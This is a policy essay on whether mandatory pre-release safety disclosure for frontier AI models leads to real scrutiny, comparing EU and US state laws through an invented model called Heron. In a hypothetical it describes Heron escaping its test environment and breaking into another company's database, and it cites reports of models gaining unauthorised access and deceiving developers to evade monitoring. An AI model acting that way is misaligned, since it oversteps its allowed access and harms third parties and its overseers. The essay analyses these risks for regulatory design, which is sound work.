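# Mandatory safety disclosure before AI models are released, and whether it leads to real scrutiny

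## What disclosure duties are and what counts as real scrutiny

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to publish safety information, or to give it to an authority, by a set time. In AI policy, the duty usually falls on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which laws tend to identify by the computing power used to train them. The deadline is often release, when a developer makes a model available to anyone outside the company, including selected partners. Disclosure duties are much older than AI. American securities law, for example, has required companies to disclose their finances since the 1930s. It remains uncertain, in AI and in other fields, how often anyone examines the disclosed information and acts on it.

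In an invented example, a developer plans to release a model called Heron on 1 June, and the law requires it to file a model report (the safety document for one model, often called a system card) thirty days earlier. In one version, the report runs to ninety pages and covers every heading in the statute. Under "misuse testing", the developer states that Heron refused 97% of requests for help with dangerous biology. An official checks that every heading is there, sends a receipt and files the report, and the developer releases Heron on 1 June.

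In a variation of this example, the developer reports the same 97% but also discloses that the test used English prompts, asked one question at a time, with the consumer product's safety filter on. A reviewer notices that business customers will reach Heron through a separate interface that has no filter, and asks the developer to repeat the test there. The refusal rate is 58%, so the developer delays the release for three weeks while it adds the filter.

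Both reports met the statute, and every sentence in the ninety-page version was true. But it didn't give enough detail for a reader to find the fault, and no reader was looking for one.

### The kinds of duty

Laws can oblige a developer to do quite different things before release. The table runs roughly from the lightest duty to the heaviest.

| Duty | What the developer must do | What stays open |
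|---|---|---|
| Notify | Tell an authority that the model exists or will soon go out | Everything about its safety |
| Publish | Post safety documents where anyone can read them | Whether a competent person reads them; confidential detail stays out |
| Submit | File documents with an authority, often in confidence | Whether the authority has staff to read them |
| Brief | Meet officials, explain the risks and answer questions | Whether the answers are accurate |
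| Give access for testing | Let a reviewer run its own tests on the model | Whether results arrive in time |
| Wait | Hold the release for a fixed period after submission | What follows if the reviewer finds a fault |
| Obtain approval | Hold the release until the authority agrees | Whether the authority ever refuses |

The duties are ordered by how much they constrain the developer, which can differ from how much scrutiny they produce. A waiting period produces no scrutiny if nobody reads the disclosure, and neither does an approval requirement if the agency approves everything. A published report, however, can attract scrutiny from a hostile and very capable academic. Most regimes combine several duties, and existing AI statutes rely mainly on duties to publish and submit.

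Approval is the only duty in the table that stops a release if the authority does nothing, and this difference matters a lot in practice.

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen disclosure regimes, treats disclosure as a form of government intervention distinct from both fixed standards and market incentives such as pollution taxes. A standard makes clear what is acceptable, whereas under a disclosure rule a firm has to infer this from how other people react to the information. Neither the firm nor its audience is required to act on the information.

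### From document to action

Disclosure reduces harm only if somebody produces the information, the developer submits it, a reviewer reads it and asks about it, the developer answers with evidence, and a person with authority acts on the answer. If any of these steps had failed in the Heron case, the unfiltered interface would have gone on sale on 1 June.

A duty to disclose often requires companies to produce information that doesn't yet exist. Fung, Graham and Weil recount that when American law began to require reports on toxic releases, companies had to set up systems to measure and add up their pollution, often for the first time. Companies could also choose among estimating techniques, and a change of technique sometimes produced a sudden drop in reported pollution with no matching drop in actual pollution. An AI developer that picks its own safety tests has much the same freedom.

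Submission can fail because the law requires the wrong information. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, call this a specification gap. Their example is California's AB 2013, which requires developers to state whether their training datasets include personal information. That statement doesn't tell a person whether her own data went into a particular model. To find out, she would need to query the dataset, which no current policy allows her to do. Submission can also fail through neglect. American unions had to file financial reports under threat of significant penalties, but the Department of Labor checked the accuracy of only a small percentage and imposed modest sanctions. Many unions filed late or incompletely.

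Reading a disclosure takes skill as well as time. Fung, Graham and Weil cite a study in which workers understood only about 60% of the safety sheets that American employers must post about hazardous chemicals. A specialist would understand more, but someone would have to pay for the specialist's time.

It matters that people can question a disclosure and get answers, because a complete document can still be wrong. Shen and colleagues use nutrition labels as a cautionary example because many advocates of AI transparency treat them as a model. In random samples from 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. Both federal agencies responsible for food labels nevertheless stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA secured only two court injunctions for misleading labelling.

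If each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 26% of the time (0.8 to the sixth power). At 90% per step, it succeeds about 53% of the time. If any step always fails, so does the chain, so longer reports achieve nothing if no one at the agency reads them. The steps surely aren't independent, though. An agency that asks hard questions will probably get better documents next time, while one that approves everything without question will get worse ones, so real regimes may cluster around high or low success rates.

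### A counterfactual test

Substantive engagement means examination by someone who can find faults and whose findings can change the model, its safeguards or the release decision. Ceremonial compliance means meeting the formal requirement in a way that could not have changed any decision. Both definitions depend on events that may never have happened, so the test has to be whether a serious fault, had there been one, would have led to a bad finding, and whether that finding would have changed anything.

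The question splits into two probabilities:

P(change | fault) = P(fault found | fault) × P(change | fault found)

The official who ticked off headings in the Heron case had almost no chance of finding the fault, so the product is close to zero whatever powers the agency held. A first-rate testing institute whose results arrive a month after release scores close to zero as well, because of the other term. (A fault found late might still lead to a patch, but it can't affect the release.)

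Three kinds of case are harder to judge by this test. One is the clean review, in which a reviewer examines a model, finds nothing, and the release proceeds on schedule. From outside, this looks like a rubber stamp. Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault, and reviewers never raise false alarms. If a reviewer would catch 80% of faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2%. If the reviewer would catch only 5%, the chance falls only to about 9.5%. So a clean review can pass the test easily, but an outsider who sees only the certificate cannot tell which kind of reviewer issued it and has to look for other evidence.

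A fault that the developer fixes while preparing the submission is harder to classify. Suppose Heron's engineers notice the unfiltered interface while filling in the section on test conditions. They repair it and file a report that shows no faults and that nobody reads. Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies, writes in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that having to produce information may prompt self-assessment and internal review at a firm. It seems right to credit the duty for the repair, and not the reviewer. But even the duty deserves credit only if the developer would have missed the fault without it, and developers also test models for their own reasons, so they might have caught it anyway.

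*Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (Craswell, 2013) distinguishes static disclosures, which help people choose better among the products already on offer, from dynamic disclosures, which give sellers a reason to improve the products. Craswell argues that the two aims need different criteria of success, even where one rule serves both. A regulator who counts only the faults that reviewers catch will therefore miss repairs made before filing, while one who counts every repair will overstate the rule's effect.

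A submission that nobody reads may still deter, because a developer may behave better when it has to sign its name to written claims. The unread submission fails the test on its own, but the regime might still pass, because deterrence needs only a real chance that someone will read a submission, just as most tax returns are never audited. Developers who file every few months will find out whether that chance is real. Even an unread submission can carry some threat if false statements in it have legal consequences, because it may become evidence in a lawsuit years later.

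### Why compliance drifts into ceremony

A disclosure regime can start with good readers and serious intentions and still end up producing long reports that nobody reads. Sociologists have been explaining how this happens for about fifty years.

Meyer and Rowan (1977) observe in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many formal structures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they improve the work. Having the right departments and procedures brings legitimacy and resources. But general rules fit particular situations badly, and following them closely would get in the way of the work. Organisations resolve this conflict by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure on display while daily work proceeds independently of it. Close inspection would expose the gap, so they minimise inspection or turn it into ritual. They rely instead on what Meyer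 and Rowan call a logic of confidence and good faith, in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job properly.

Meyer and Rowan insist that the confidence is not fraudulent, and that it may even be the most reasonable way to get people to do their best in an awkward position. That makes the theory more worrying for a regulator, because looking for dishonest developers would miss most of the problem.

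Their paper illustrates its argument with schools, hospitals and firms but does not test it on data. The argument implies that ceremony should be more common where outsiders find the output hard to judge, as with a high-school graduate, and weaker where customers or officials can inspect each product and reject it, as with a car. Frontier AI looks close to the graduate, because AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested.

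Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, showed how the legal system can contribute to the drift. In work on American civil-rights law from 1992 onwards, she described how employers responded to vague anti-discrimination statutes by creating equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Judges later came to treat the existence of those structures as evidence of compliance, so the regulated firms had in effect helped to write the standard. Under a vague AI statute, each developer's safety framework (its standing document on how it assesses and limits severe risks) could gradually become the definition of adequate care in the same way. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems of control and spend less effort on the underlying activity, while organisations rearrange their work to leave an auditable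 trail. An auditor working this way on Heron would confirm that a misuse-testing procedure existed and that someone had signed it off, but would never try the unfiltered interface.

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) located several hundred disclosure statutes in three American states, surveyed the empirical literature on whether such rules work, and concluded that they chronically fail. They argue that success requires lawmakers, disclosers and recipients to do too many unlikely things, and that disclosure can crowd out better regulation. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their later book, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "cannot be fixed".

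That conclusion seems too strong for disclosure to a regulator. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are criticizing the standard forms that lenders and hospitals hand to laypeople, and much of their explanation rests on how laypeople decide. *TMI?*, Bubb's (2015) review of their book, describes the typical case as an inexperienced person facing an unfamiliar, complex choice, such as a first-time home buyer with forty-nine disclosure documents at the closing. People in that position sensibly avoid decisions and skip the paperwork. A salaried reviewer with technical training is in a very different position. Orts cites tax returns, and the reports that large financial institutions must give the Federal Reserve, as mandated disclosure that few people would abolish. Craswell, who says he agrees with roughly 85% of what Ben-Shahar and Schneider write, objects that they never state a criterion for success,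 which matters because every disclosure rule fails if the criterion is strict enough.

Their critique holds up only for lawmakers and disclosers. Legislators do choose disclosure as an easy compromise, and firms do comply in ways that defeat its purpose. After American law required food makers to disclose sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient. Shen and colleagues explain that over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty. The AI equivalent would be a model report that lists every conceivable danger and so gives a reviewer no idea where to look.

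### When disclosure changes behaviour

Fung, Graham and Weil reach a more mixed verdict than Ben-Shahar and Schneider, and one that is more useful for designing a rule. They distinguish between a policy that has effects and one that is effective. If shoppers read nutrition labels and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, the label has changed their behaviour without reducing heart disease. A policy is effective only if users take in the information and act differently, disclosers notice, and the disclosers respond in a way that advances the policy's aim.

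In their account, the cycle starts when information becomes embedded in decisions people already make. This depends on whether the information helps users reach their goals, fits the way they normally choose, and makes sense to them. In the companion article, *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) call for the information to also become embedded in the routine decisions of the firms that disclose it.

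Their best-known case is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County. In most communities, restaurant inspection records stay in government files, but since 1998 the county has required restaurants to post a letter grade from A to C in the window. Diners see the grade when choosing where to eat, and they know the scale from school. Early research that the book cites found higher revenue for restaurants with high grades and lower revenue for those with a C, along with better hygiene and fewer hospital admissions for food-related illness. The health results deserve caution because they come from the policy's first years, and the book itself presents them as early findings.

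Two features of the restaurant case matter for AI. Public inspectors assigned the grades, so the county did not rely on restaurants' own accounts of their kitchens, and diners could easily eat elsewhere. Nobody can yet summarize a frontier model's safety in a letter grade, and people cannot avoid a dangerous model's risks by declining to use it, because other people's misuse can still harm them. Before release, the user of the disclosure who matters is the reviewer. Embedding the information then means giving reviewers a report they can check, while the release date can still change, so that they can use it in a decision they actually have to make.

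Evidence from environmental law supports this. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, finds from quantitative and qualitative case studies that mandatory disclosure rules often fail to change behaviour. Persuasion and market pressure did not drive improvement in those cases, and rules backed by a legal mechanism showed the most promise. The article is more pessimistic than Fung, Graham and Weil, who give consumer and community pressure a large role. This disagreement matters less for a duty owed to an authority, because both accounts give a central role to officials who check what is disclosed. Fung, Graham and Weil say that disclosure policies do not work unless someone enforces them. Bommasani and colleagues likewise recommend "trust but verify" for frontier AI, with developers publishing information and independent parties checking their safety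 claims.

Shen and colleagues warn that policing disclosure can draw enforcement staff away from worse practices, citing co-author Daniel Ho's 2012 study of restaurant grading. If an AI agency has ten engineers, every week they spend confirming that reports contain the right headings is a week they do not spend testing models.

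## What AI law now requires before release

The invented law in the Heron example made the developer file its report thirty days before release. Neither the European Union nor any of the three American states with frontier AI laws has gone that far. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all rely on documents that developers write about their own models, and none of them makes a developer hold a release while somebody reads. (China's filing system and the US executive orders on AI follow different designs.)

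The 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties for model developers on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which it identifies mainly by training compute. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out these general duties in more detail. Signing the Code is optional and isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. The Act's duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

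California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its main requirement is that developers publish a company safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model (statute text archived in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amendment to it in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended act follows California's wording closely (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Illinois then became the third state to use the same template, and added an independent audit (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the engrossed bill, a version from before the governor's signature, developers must register from 2027 and hire auditors from 2028 (Illinois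 General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

### The duties side by side

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of models with systemic risk, in practice those above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California | As in California |
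| What they submit | Notification, safety framework, model report | Safety framework, transparency report, summaries of risk from internal use | California's documents, plus a registration statement | New York's documents, plus an annual audit report |
| Who receives it | The AI Office, a part of the European Commission | The public; the Office of Emergency Services gets the internal-use summaries | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services gets the summaries and the registration | The public; the state emergency agency gets the summaries and registration, and shares the audit report with the Attorney General |
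| By when | Framework at least two weeks before release, with access for the AI Office within five business days; model report by release, or up to 15 business days later | Transparency report by release; summaries every three months | As in California; registration before operating | As in New York; audit report within 30 days of the developer receiving it |
| Must release wait for a review? | No | No | No | No |
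| What the developer may redact | From the AI Office's copy, only what national security law requires | Material on trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything another law protects | As in California | As in California, even in the audit report that officials receive |

In New York and Illinois, large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, plus whatever else the responsible office decides to require. This duty is less strict than it sounds, because a developer with a dangerous model can register as easily as any other if its paperwork is in order. Registration does tell the state whom to contact, and developers' payments fund the office that administers the law. That funding may matter more than the contact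 details.

Companies can use much the same safety framework for all these regimes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the EU Code and also on SB 53. The regimes differ much more in who reads the documents and when than in what the documents must say.

### Publishing at release and filing earlier

SB 53 requires the transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new frontier model, and New York and Illinois use the same phrase. A developer can therefore publish the report and release the model at the same time. Suppose Heron's developer does this at 9 a.m. on 1 June. An academic who reads quickly might notice by noon that nobody tested the unfiltered interface, but business customers would already have been using it for three hours. Even if she could easily find the fault,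 she would be too late to change the release decision. The developer could add a filter that afternoon, but not if it had released the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, because other people would then hold copies.

The EU process starts earlier. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. A signatory to the Code must then confirm its safety framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets access to the framework within five business days of this confirmation, which can be as late as about a week before release. A developer that notifies the Commission when it plans the training run will have sent the framework months before release.

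The framework describes how a company handles risk in general, but the evidence about a particular model is in the model report, which signatories owe to the AI Office only by the time of release. They may send the model report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they provide an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the developer judges the risk acceptable, what would undermine that judgement, how it decided to go ahead, and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape. Test results, the account of how the tests were run and any reports by outside evaluators can come later. For Heron, an official could receive the developer's reasons at the start of June and the evidence for them around 22 June.

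So the EU timetable for model-specific evidence is barely better than California's, and at its loosest it is worse. Its one real advantage, which CSET stresses, is that the developer must go through the whole risk process before releasing a model and again before a significant update. Engineers therefore have to examine the model in time, even if no official does. In one of the earlier variations, Heron's engineers found the unfiltered interface just by filling in a form, and much of the benefit of a rule like this could come from such discoveries. But officials can't confirm that the engineers examined the model until the report arrives.

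The Code has stricter rules for changes to a model already on the market. If a deliberate change undermines the original case for the model's safety, the signatory must finish a new assessment and update its report before releasing the change. It may still send the updated report to the AI Office up to five business days after confirming it.

### Public readers and official readers

California's transparency report is public, and much of it would fit on one page. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. A system card that includes these items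 meets the requirement.

Catastrophic risk is narrowly defined here as a foreseeable contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out serious criminal conduct or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer can summarise its assessment of these risks and leave out everything else.

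Samwald and colleagues ask for much more in the EU model report. The developer must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explain how it ran and scored each test and how it drew out the model's full abilities. For every relevant evaluation, it must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The report must also state the assumptions about how customers will use the model and build it into other systems.

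Heron's claim of a 97% refusal rate, with no further detail, would probably count as a summary of results in California. Under the Code, the developer would also have to disclose that it tested one question at a time with the consumer filter on, and its assumptions about use ought to mention business customers. An official could find the fault from that document, but a member of the public reading the California version would have to guess at it.

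California requires "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with the frontier developer". A sceptical reader can use it to ask about the interface, but the statute doesn't require the developer to answer.

SB 53 lets a developer redact whatever it needs to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But the statute doesn't routinely give officials access to that text. The Attorney General could presumably get it in litigation, probably long after the model is released.

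New York had a stronger version of this. The act the governor signed in December 2025 required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and the Attorney General, and to commission an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The March 2026 amendment repealed the article containing these requirements and replaced it with California's template. The new transparency and reporting sections include neither requirement.

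Public readers still have several advantages. Some academics and rival developers know more about a given test than anyone in government, and they can embarrass a company without asking permission. They can also compare different companies' reports. The AI Office sees nearly everything but is bound by confidentiality rules, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether its staff read a report closely or merely stored it. The clean-review problem from the Heron discussion applies fully here. A signatory can satisfy the Code by sending the AI Office a public link or by using a secure channel. If it chooses the secure channel, only a handful of people may read the most detailed safety document about a model.

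Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets the unredacted documents and any other material the work reasonably requires, although the developer may forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read on its premises. State officials receive the auditor's report with redactions, even if they specifically request it. Yet the bill also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that the drafters may have expected officials to have them.

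### Which models and companies fall under the laws

These requirements apply only to developers whose models exceed a compute threshold. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, which GPT-4 had apparently already crossed, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*, an article on an early draft of the Code. The three states set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

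A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six operations per parameter per token. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on.) Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Suppose Heron has 300 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens:

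6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

If a model's training compute is well above the EU threshold but well below the American one, its developer must notify the Commission, assess systemic risks and, if it has signed the Code, write a model report before releasing the model in Europe. The developer can release the same model in California without publishing anything under SB 53.

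Later training can turn a model into a frontier model under state law, because the laws count the computation used in the original run together with that used in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer trains the model towards the better ones. Heron would need more than 6.4 × 10^25 further operations to qualify, nearly twice the number used in its original training.

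Suppose the developer runs reinforcement learning on 30 trillion tokens of Heron's own attempts. Training on them, at six operations per parameter per token, adds 5.4 × 10^25 operations and brings the total to 9.0 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold. Generating them, at about two operations per parameter per token, adds another 1.8 × 10^25. The total is then 1.08 × 10^26, and SB 53 applies. "Computing for" reinforcement learning seems to include the generation step, but the statute has no counting method. The developer does the calculation, and outsiders have no logs to check it against.

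Once Heron crosses the threshold, its developer must publish a transparency report with the new version, and again whenever it deploys a "substantially modified" one. SB 53 doesn't define that phrase. Instead, a large developer's safety framework must describe how the company decides when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. Each company therefore sets its own criteria and must follow them, since breaking its own framework is a violation. But a company that counts fewer modifications as substantial can comply while publishing less than one that counts more.

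The Code leaves less to the developer's discretion. A signatory must update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the original justification. The Code's examples include further training, access to additional tools, more computing power when the model answers, and a material change in how customers use it. Opening the unfiltered interface a month after Heron's launch would plausibly count, but it might not in California, because the model itself would be unchanged. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is less than a month away.

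The state laws also set a revenue threshold. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but earned $500 million or less in the previous calendar year has to publish only the basic facts, such as the model's languages and uses. It must still report critical safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't need a safety framework or have to summarise any risk assessment. Money from investors doesn't count as revenue, so a new laboratory with billions in funding and no product yet would count as small when it released its first model. The EU threshold has no revenue floor, although the Code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized firms.

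Companies that adapt someone else's model mostly escape the state duties too. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute to train a frontier model. On the most natural reading, that excludes a firm that downloads a very large open model and removes its safeguards with a little fine-tuning. The California legislature's findings acknowledge part of this gap, noting that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

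### Models in use before release

The laws mainly require reports when a model is released, but a developer may use the model for months before then for coding, research or testing. SB 53 doesn't count internal use as deployment. It also doesn't count giving the model to a third party primarily to develop or evaluate it, so outside testers can have the model before any transparency report is due.

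*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, reports that AI models have already exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). A model could do this before it is released.

Suppose Heron's developer tests the model's hacking ability in early April, eight weeks before release, and Heron escapes the test environment and breaks into another company's database. A safety report due on 1 June would come too late to warn that company.

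Incident reporting helps only partly, and it comes after the harm. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most of the definition depends on death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A break-in that injures nobody would have to qualify under the remaining clause, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether Heron's escape from the test environment meets that description, and whether it falls under the clause's exclusion for behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. The EU Code fits the case better because signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that their model was involved. If Heron's developer had signed the Code and learned of the break-in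 on 6 April, its deadline would be 11 April.

SB 53 covers internal use through separate requirements. A large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Every three months, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk. New York and Illinois copied the idea. These summaries are confidential, and California exempts them from its public records law.

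This is the only part of SB 53 that routinely puts risk information about an unreleased model in front of an official, but it is weak. The state gets only a summary of the assessment. A developer can replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing, whereas in New York the office has to agree. Because the duty covers "any assessment", a company that rarely does assessments will have little to send. With filings at the end of March and June, the state might not learn of Heron's early April break-in until four weeks after the release, unless the break-in also counted as an incident.

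Disclosure could be triggered earlier in several ways. According to The Decoder, the first draft of the EU Code would have had developers report the largest models two weeks before training began. Officials would have had plenty of time but almost nothing to examine, because the model would not yet have existed. The final Code uses forecasts as a partial substitute. Signatories must estimate in their frameworks when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far, and each model report must outline how the company intends to develop the model it covers over the next six months. The AI Office could use these forecasts to book experts in advance.

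A more promising time to require disclosure is when a developer decides to start using a model widely inside the company. By then test results exist, and the release date is usually still open. SB 53 already comes close, since it requires the developer's safety framework to explain how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". A legislature could require the developer to send that review to an official when it makes the decision. The difficulty is defining "extensively", because developers produce many intermediate versions of a model, and a rule that covered all of them would overwhelm the official with near-identical reports. A rule based on the number of staff or agents using the model, or on its access to the company's own code, might work. The report would also have to be confidential, because it would describe an unreleased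 product.

### The argument over SB 53

The best argument for SB 53 starts from legislators' uncertainty about which AI rules will work. Singer and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which legislators who regulate early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Because companies hold much of the expertise, SB 53 lets them design their own risk practices but makes them disclose the evidence. In Singer and colleagues' account, it also gives government bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended this combination in the California Report of 2025, and the legislature cited their work in the statute. Singer and colleagues call the law a first step that should inform later ones, and say that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

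The writing group had close ties to the people it was writing about. One member has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The group was therefore probably well informed about practicalities, and may have judged the law a little generously.

Critics object that SB 53 verifies nothing, and much of the statute's wording supports them. The Office of Emergency Services "shall review" developers' critical safety incident reports, but the statute doesn't require it to review the quarterly summaries, and the transparency reports don't go to the office. The statute gives no official the power to test a model or demand the data behind a claim. Of the six steps from document to action, SB 53 ensures only that developers produce information and submit it, and the later steps depend on volunteers.

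Two provisions of the law address this problem. A developer faces a civil penalty for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. The second provision, which seems stronger, protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report a violation to the Attorney General. An engineer who knows that Heron's 97% came from a filtered test can see that the figure is misleading without access rights or expert help, and she may be the person best placed to scrutinize the report. But she has to be willing to come forward, and protecting her does not help uncover faults that everyone at the company has missed.

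Whether SB 53 succeeds depends heavily on its purpose, because it could supply good evidence for future laws while having almost no effect on the release of any particular model. Each developer defines its own risk thresholds, which weakens the evidence, since two companies can both report staying below a threshold and mean quite different things. The state's annual report won't resolve this, because it covers only critical safety incidents, anonymised and aggregated across the few frontier developers.

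Illinois has responded to the objection by requiring audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the change as a move from transparency to verification, since the state no longer relies solely on documents that developers write themselves. But the auditor reports only on the developer's internal controls and on whether it has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties. If the developer's framework calls for weak tests and the developer ran them faithfully, the auditor can report full compliance. Michael Power described this drift towards auditing systems of control.

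The audit is also annual, so a developer that releases three models between audits will release all of them before the auditor reports. An auditor could still catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run, and that prospect might make the company run it. The first audits aren't due until 2028, so there won't be evidence of this deterrent effect for some time.

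## Writing a safety submission that can be checked

An Illinois auditor may one day confirm that a developer fully followed its safety framework, even if the framework promised almost nothing. Any reviewer who works from documents has the same problem. If Heron's developer writes that "Heron resists misuse", nobody can prove the claim wrong, because the developer hasn't said what counts as misuse, who attempted it, or how many attempts would have to succeed before the company changed its mind.

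A checkable version is longer. Suppose the developer has put a filter on the business interface and run its biology test again:

> Between 13 and 24 April, twelve contractors with graduate training in biology made 300 attempts to get Heron to supply the missing steps in 30 dangerous laboratory procedures. They used the business interface with its filter on, in English and Spanish, and sent up to twenty messages per conversation. Two graders compared every transcript with a written answer key and found no successful attempt. We had decided on 1 April that a single success would delay the release. We did not test images, other languages, or copies of Heron that customers have trained further.

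| Part | In Heron's report | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Heron doesn't supply the missing steps in 30 procedures | Ask whether these are the right 30 |
| Evidence | 300 transcripts, with no success according to two graders | Grade a sample again |
| Test conditions | Business interface, filter on, two languages, up to twenty messages | Repeat the test, or change one condition |
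| Threshold | One success would have delayed release | Compare the result with the decision |
| What nobody tested | Images, other languages, customised copies | Start there |

The report needs to include the date the threshold was set, because a company that picks its threshold after seeing the results can always pass. Developers have the least reason to include a list of what they didn't test, because it draws attention to weaknesses, but that list probably saves a reviewer more time than anything else in the report.

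A handful of transcripts can help a reviewer confirm the test conditions, but not the result. In Heron's original test, 3% of the dangerous requests got through, so the five random samples that the EU Code requires would have included a failure only about 14% of the time (1 − 0.97^5). But any one of the five would have shown that the testers were asking single questions in English.

### What 300 clean attempts can show

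"No successful attacks in 300 attempts" sounds close to proof. Suppose that every attempt has the same probability p of getting past the safeguards, and that the attempts are independent of one another. The chance that all 300 fail is then:

(1 − p)^300

If p is 1%, the chance of a clean test is about 5%, so statisticians put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out 1%, and at that rate a million similar attempts would produce about 10,000 failures. After a clean test, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so the developer would need about 300,000 clean attempts to bring it down to one in 100,000.

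Even the 1% bound is valid only if the attempts were independent, and in Heron's test they probably weren't. Twelve contractors made 25 attempts each, and people tend to reuse their favourite tricks. In the extreme case, if each contractor's attempts all succeed or all fail together, the test contains only twelve independent trials and the bound rises to about 22%.

Real attackers fit the assumption even less well, because they read each refusal and adjust the next message. They look for the weakest interface and can keep trying for weeks. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, and one who learns from failures will usually do better. An attacker who finds a working method can also post it online, and others who use it will succeed far more often than 1% of the time.

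A failure rate applies only to attempts like those in the test, so a reviewer also needs to know how skilled the testers were, how many hours they had, whether they could adapt their attacks, and how close the best attempt came to succeeding. Ten experts who spend a month building on each other's near misses may reveal more than 10,000 automated prompts, although their result is harder to express as a percentage.

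### Piper Alpha and the first offshore safety cases

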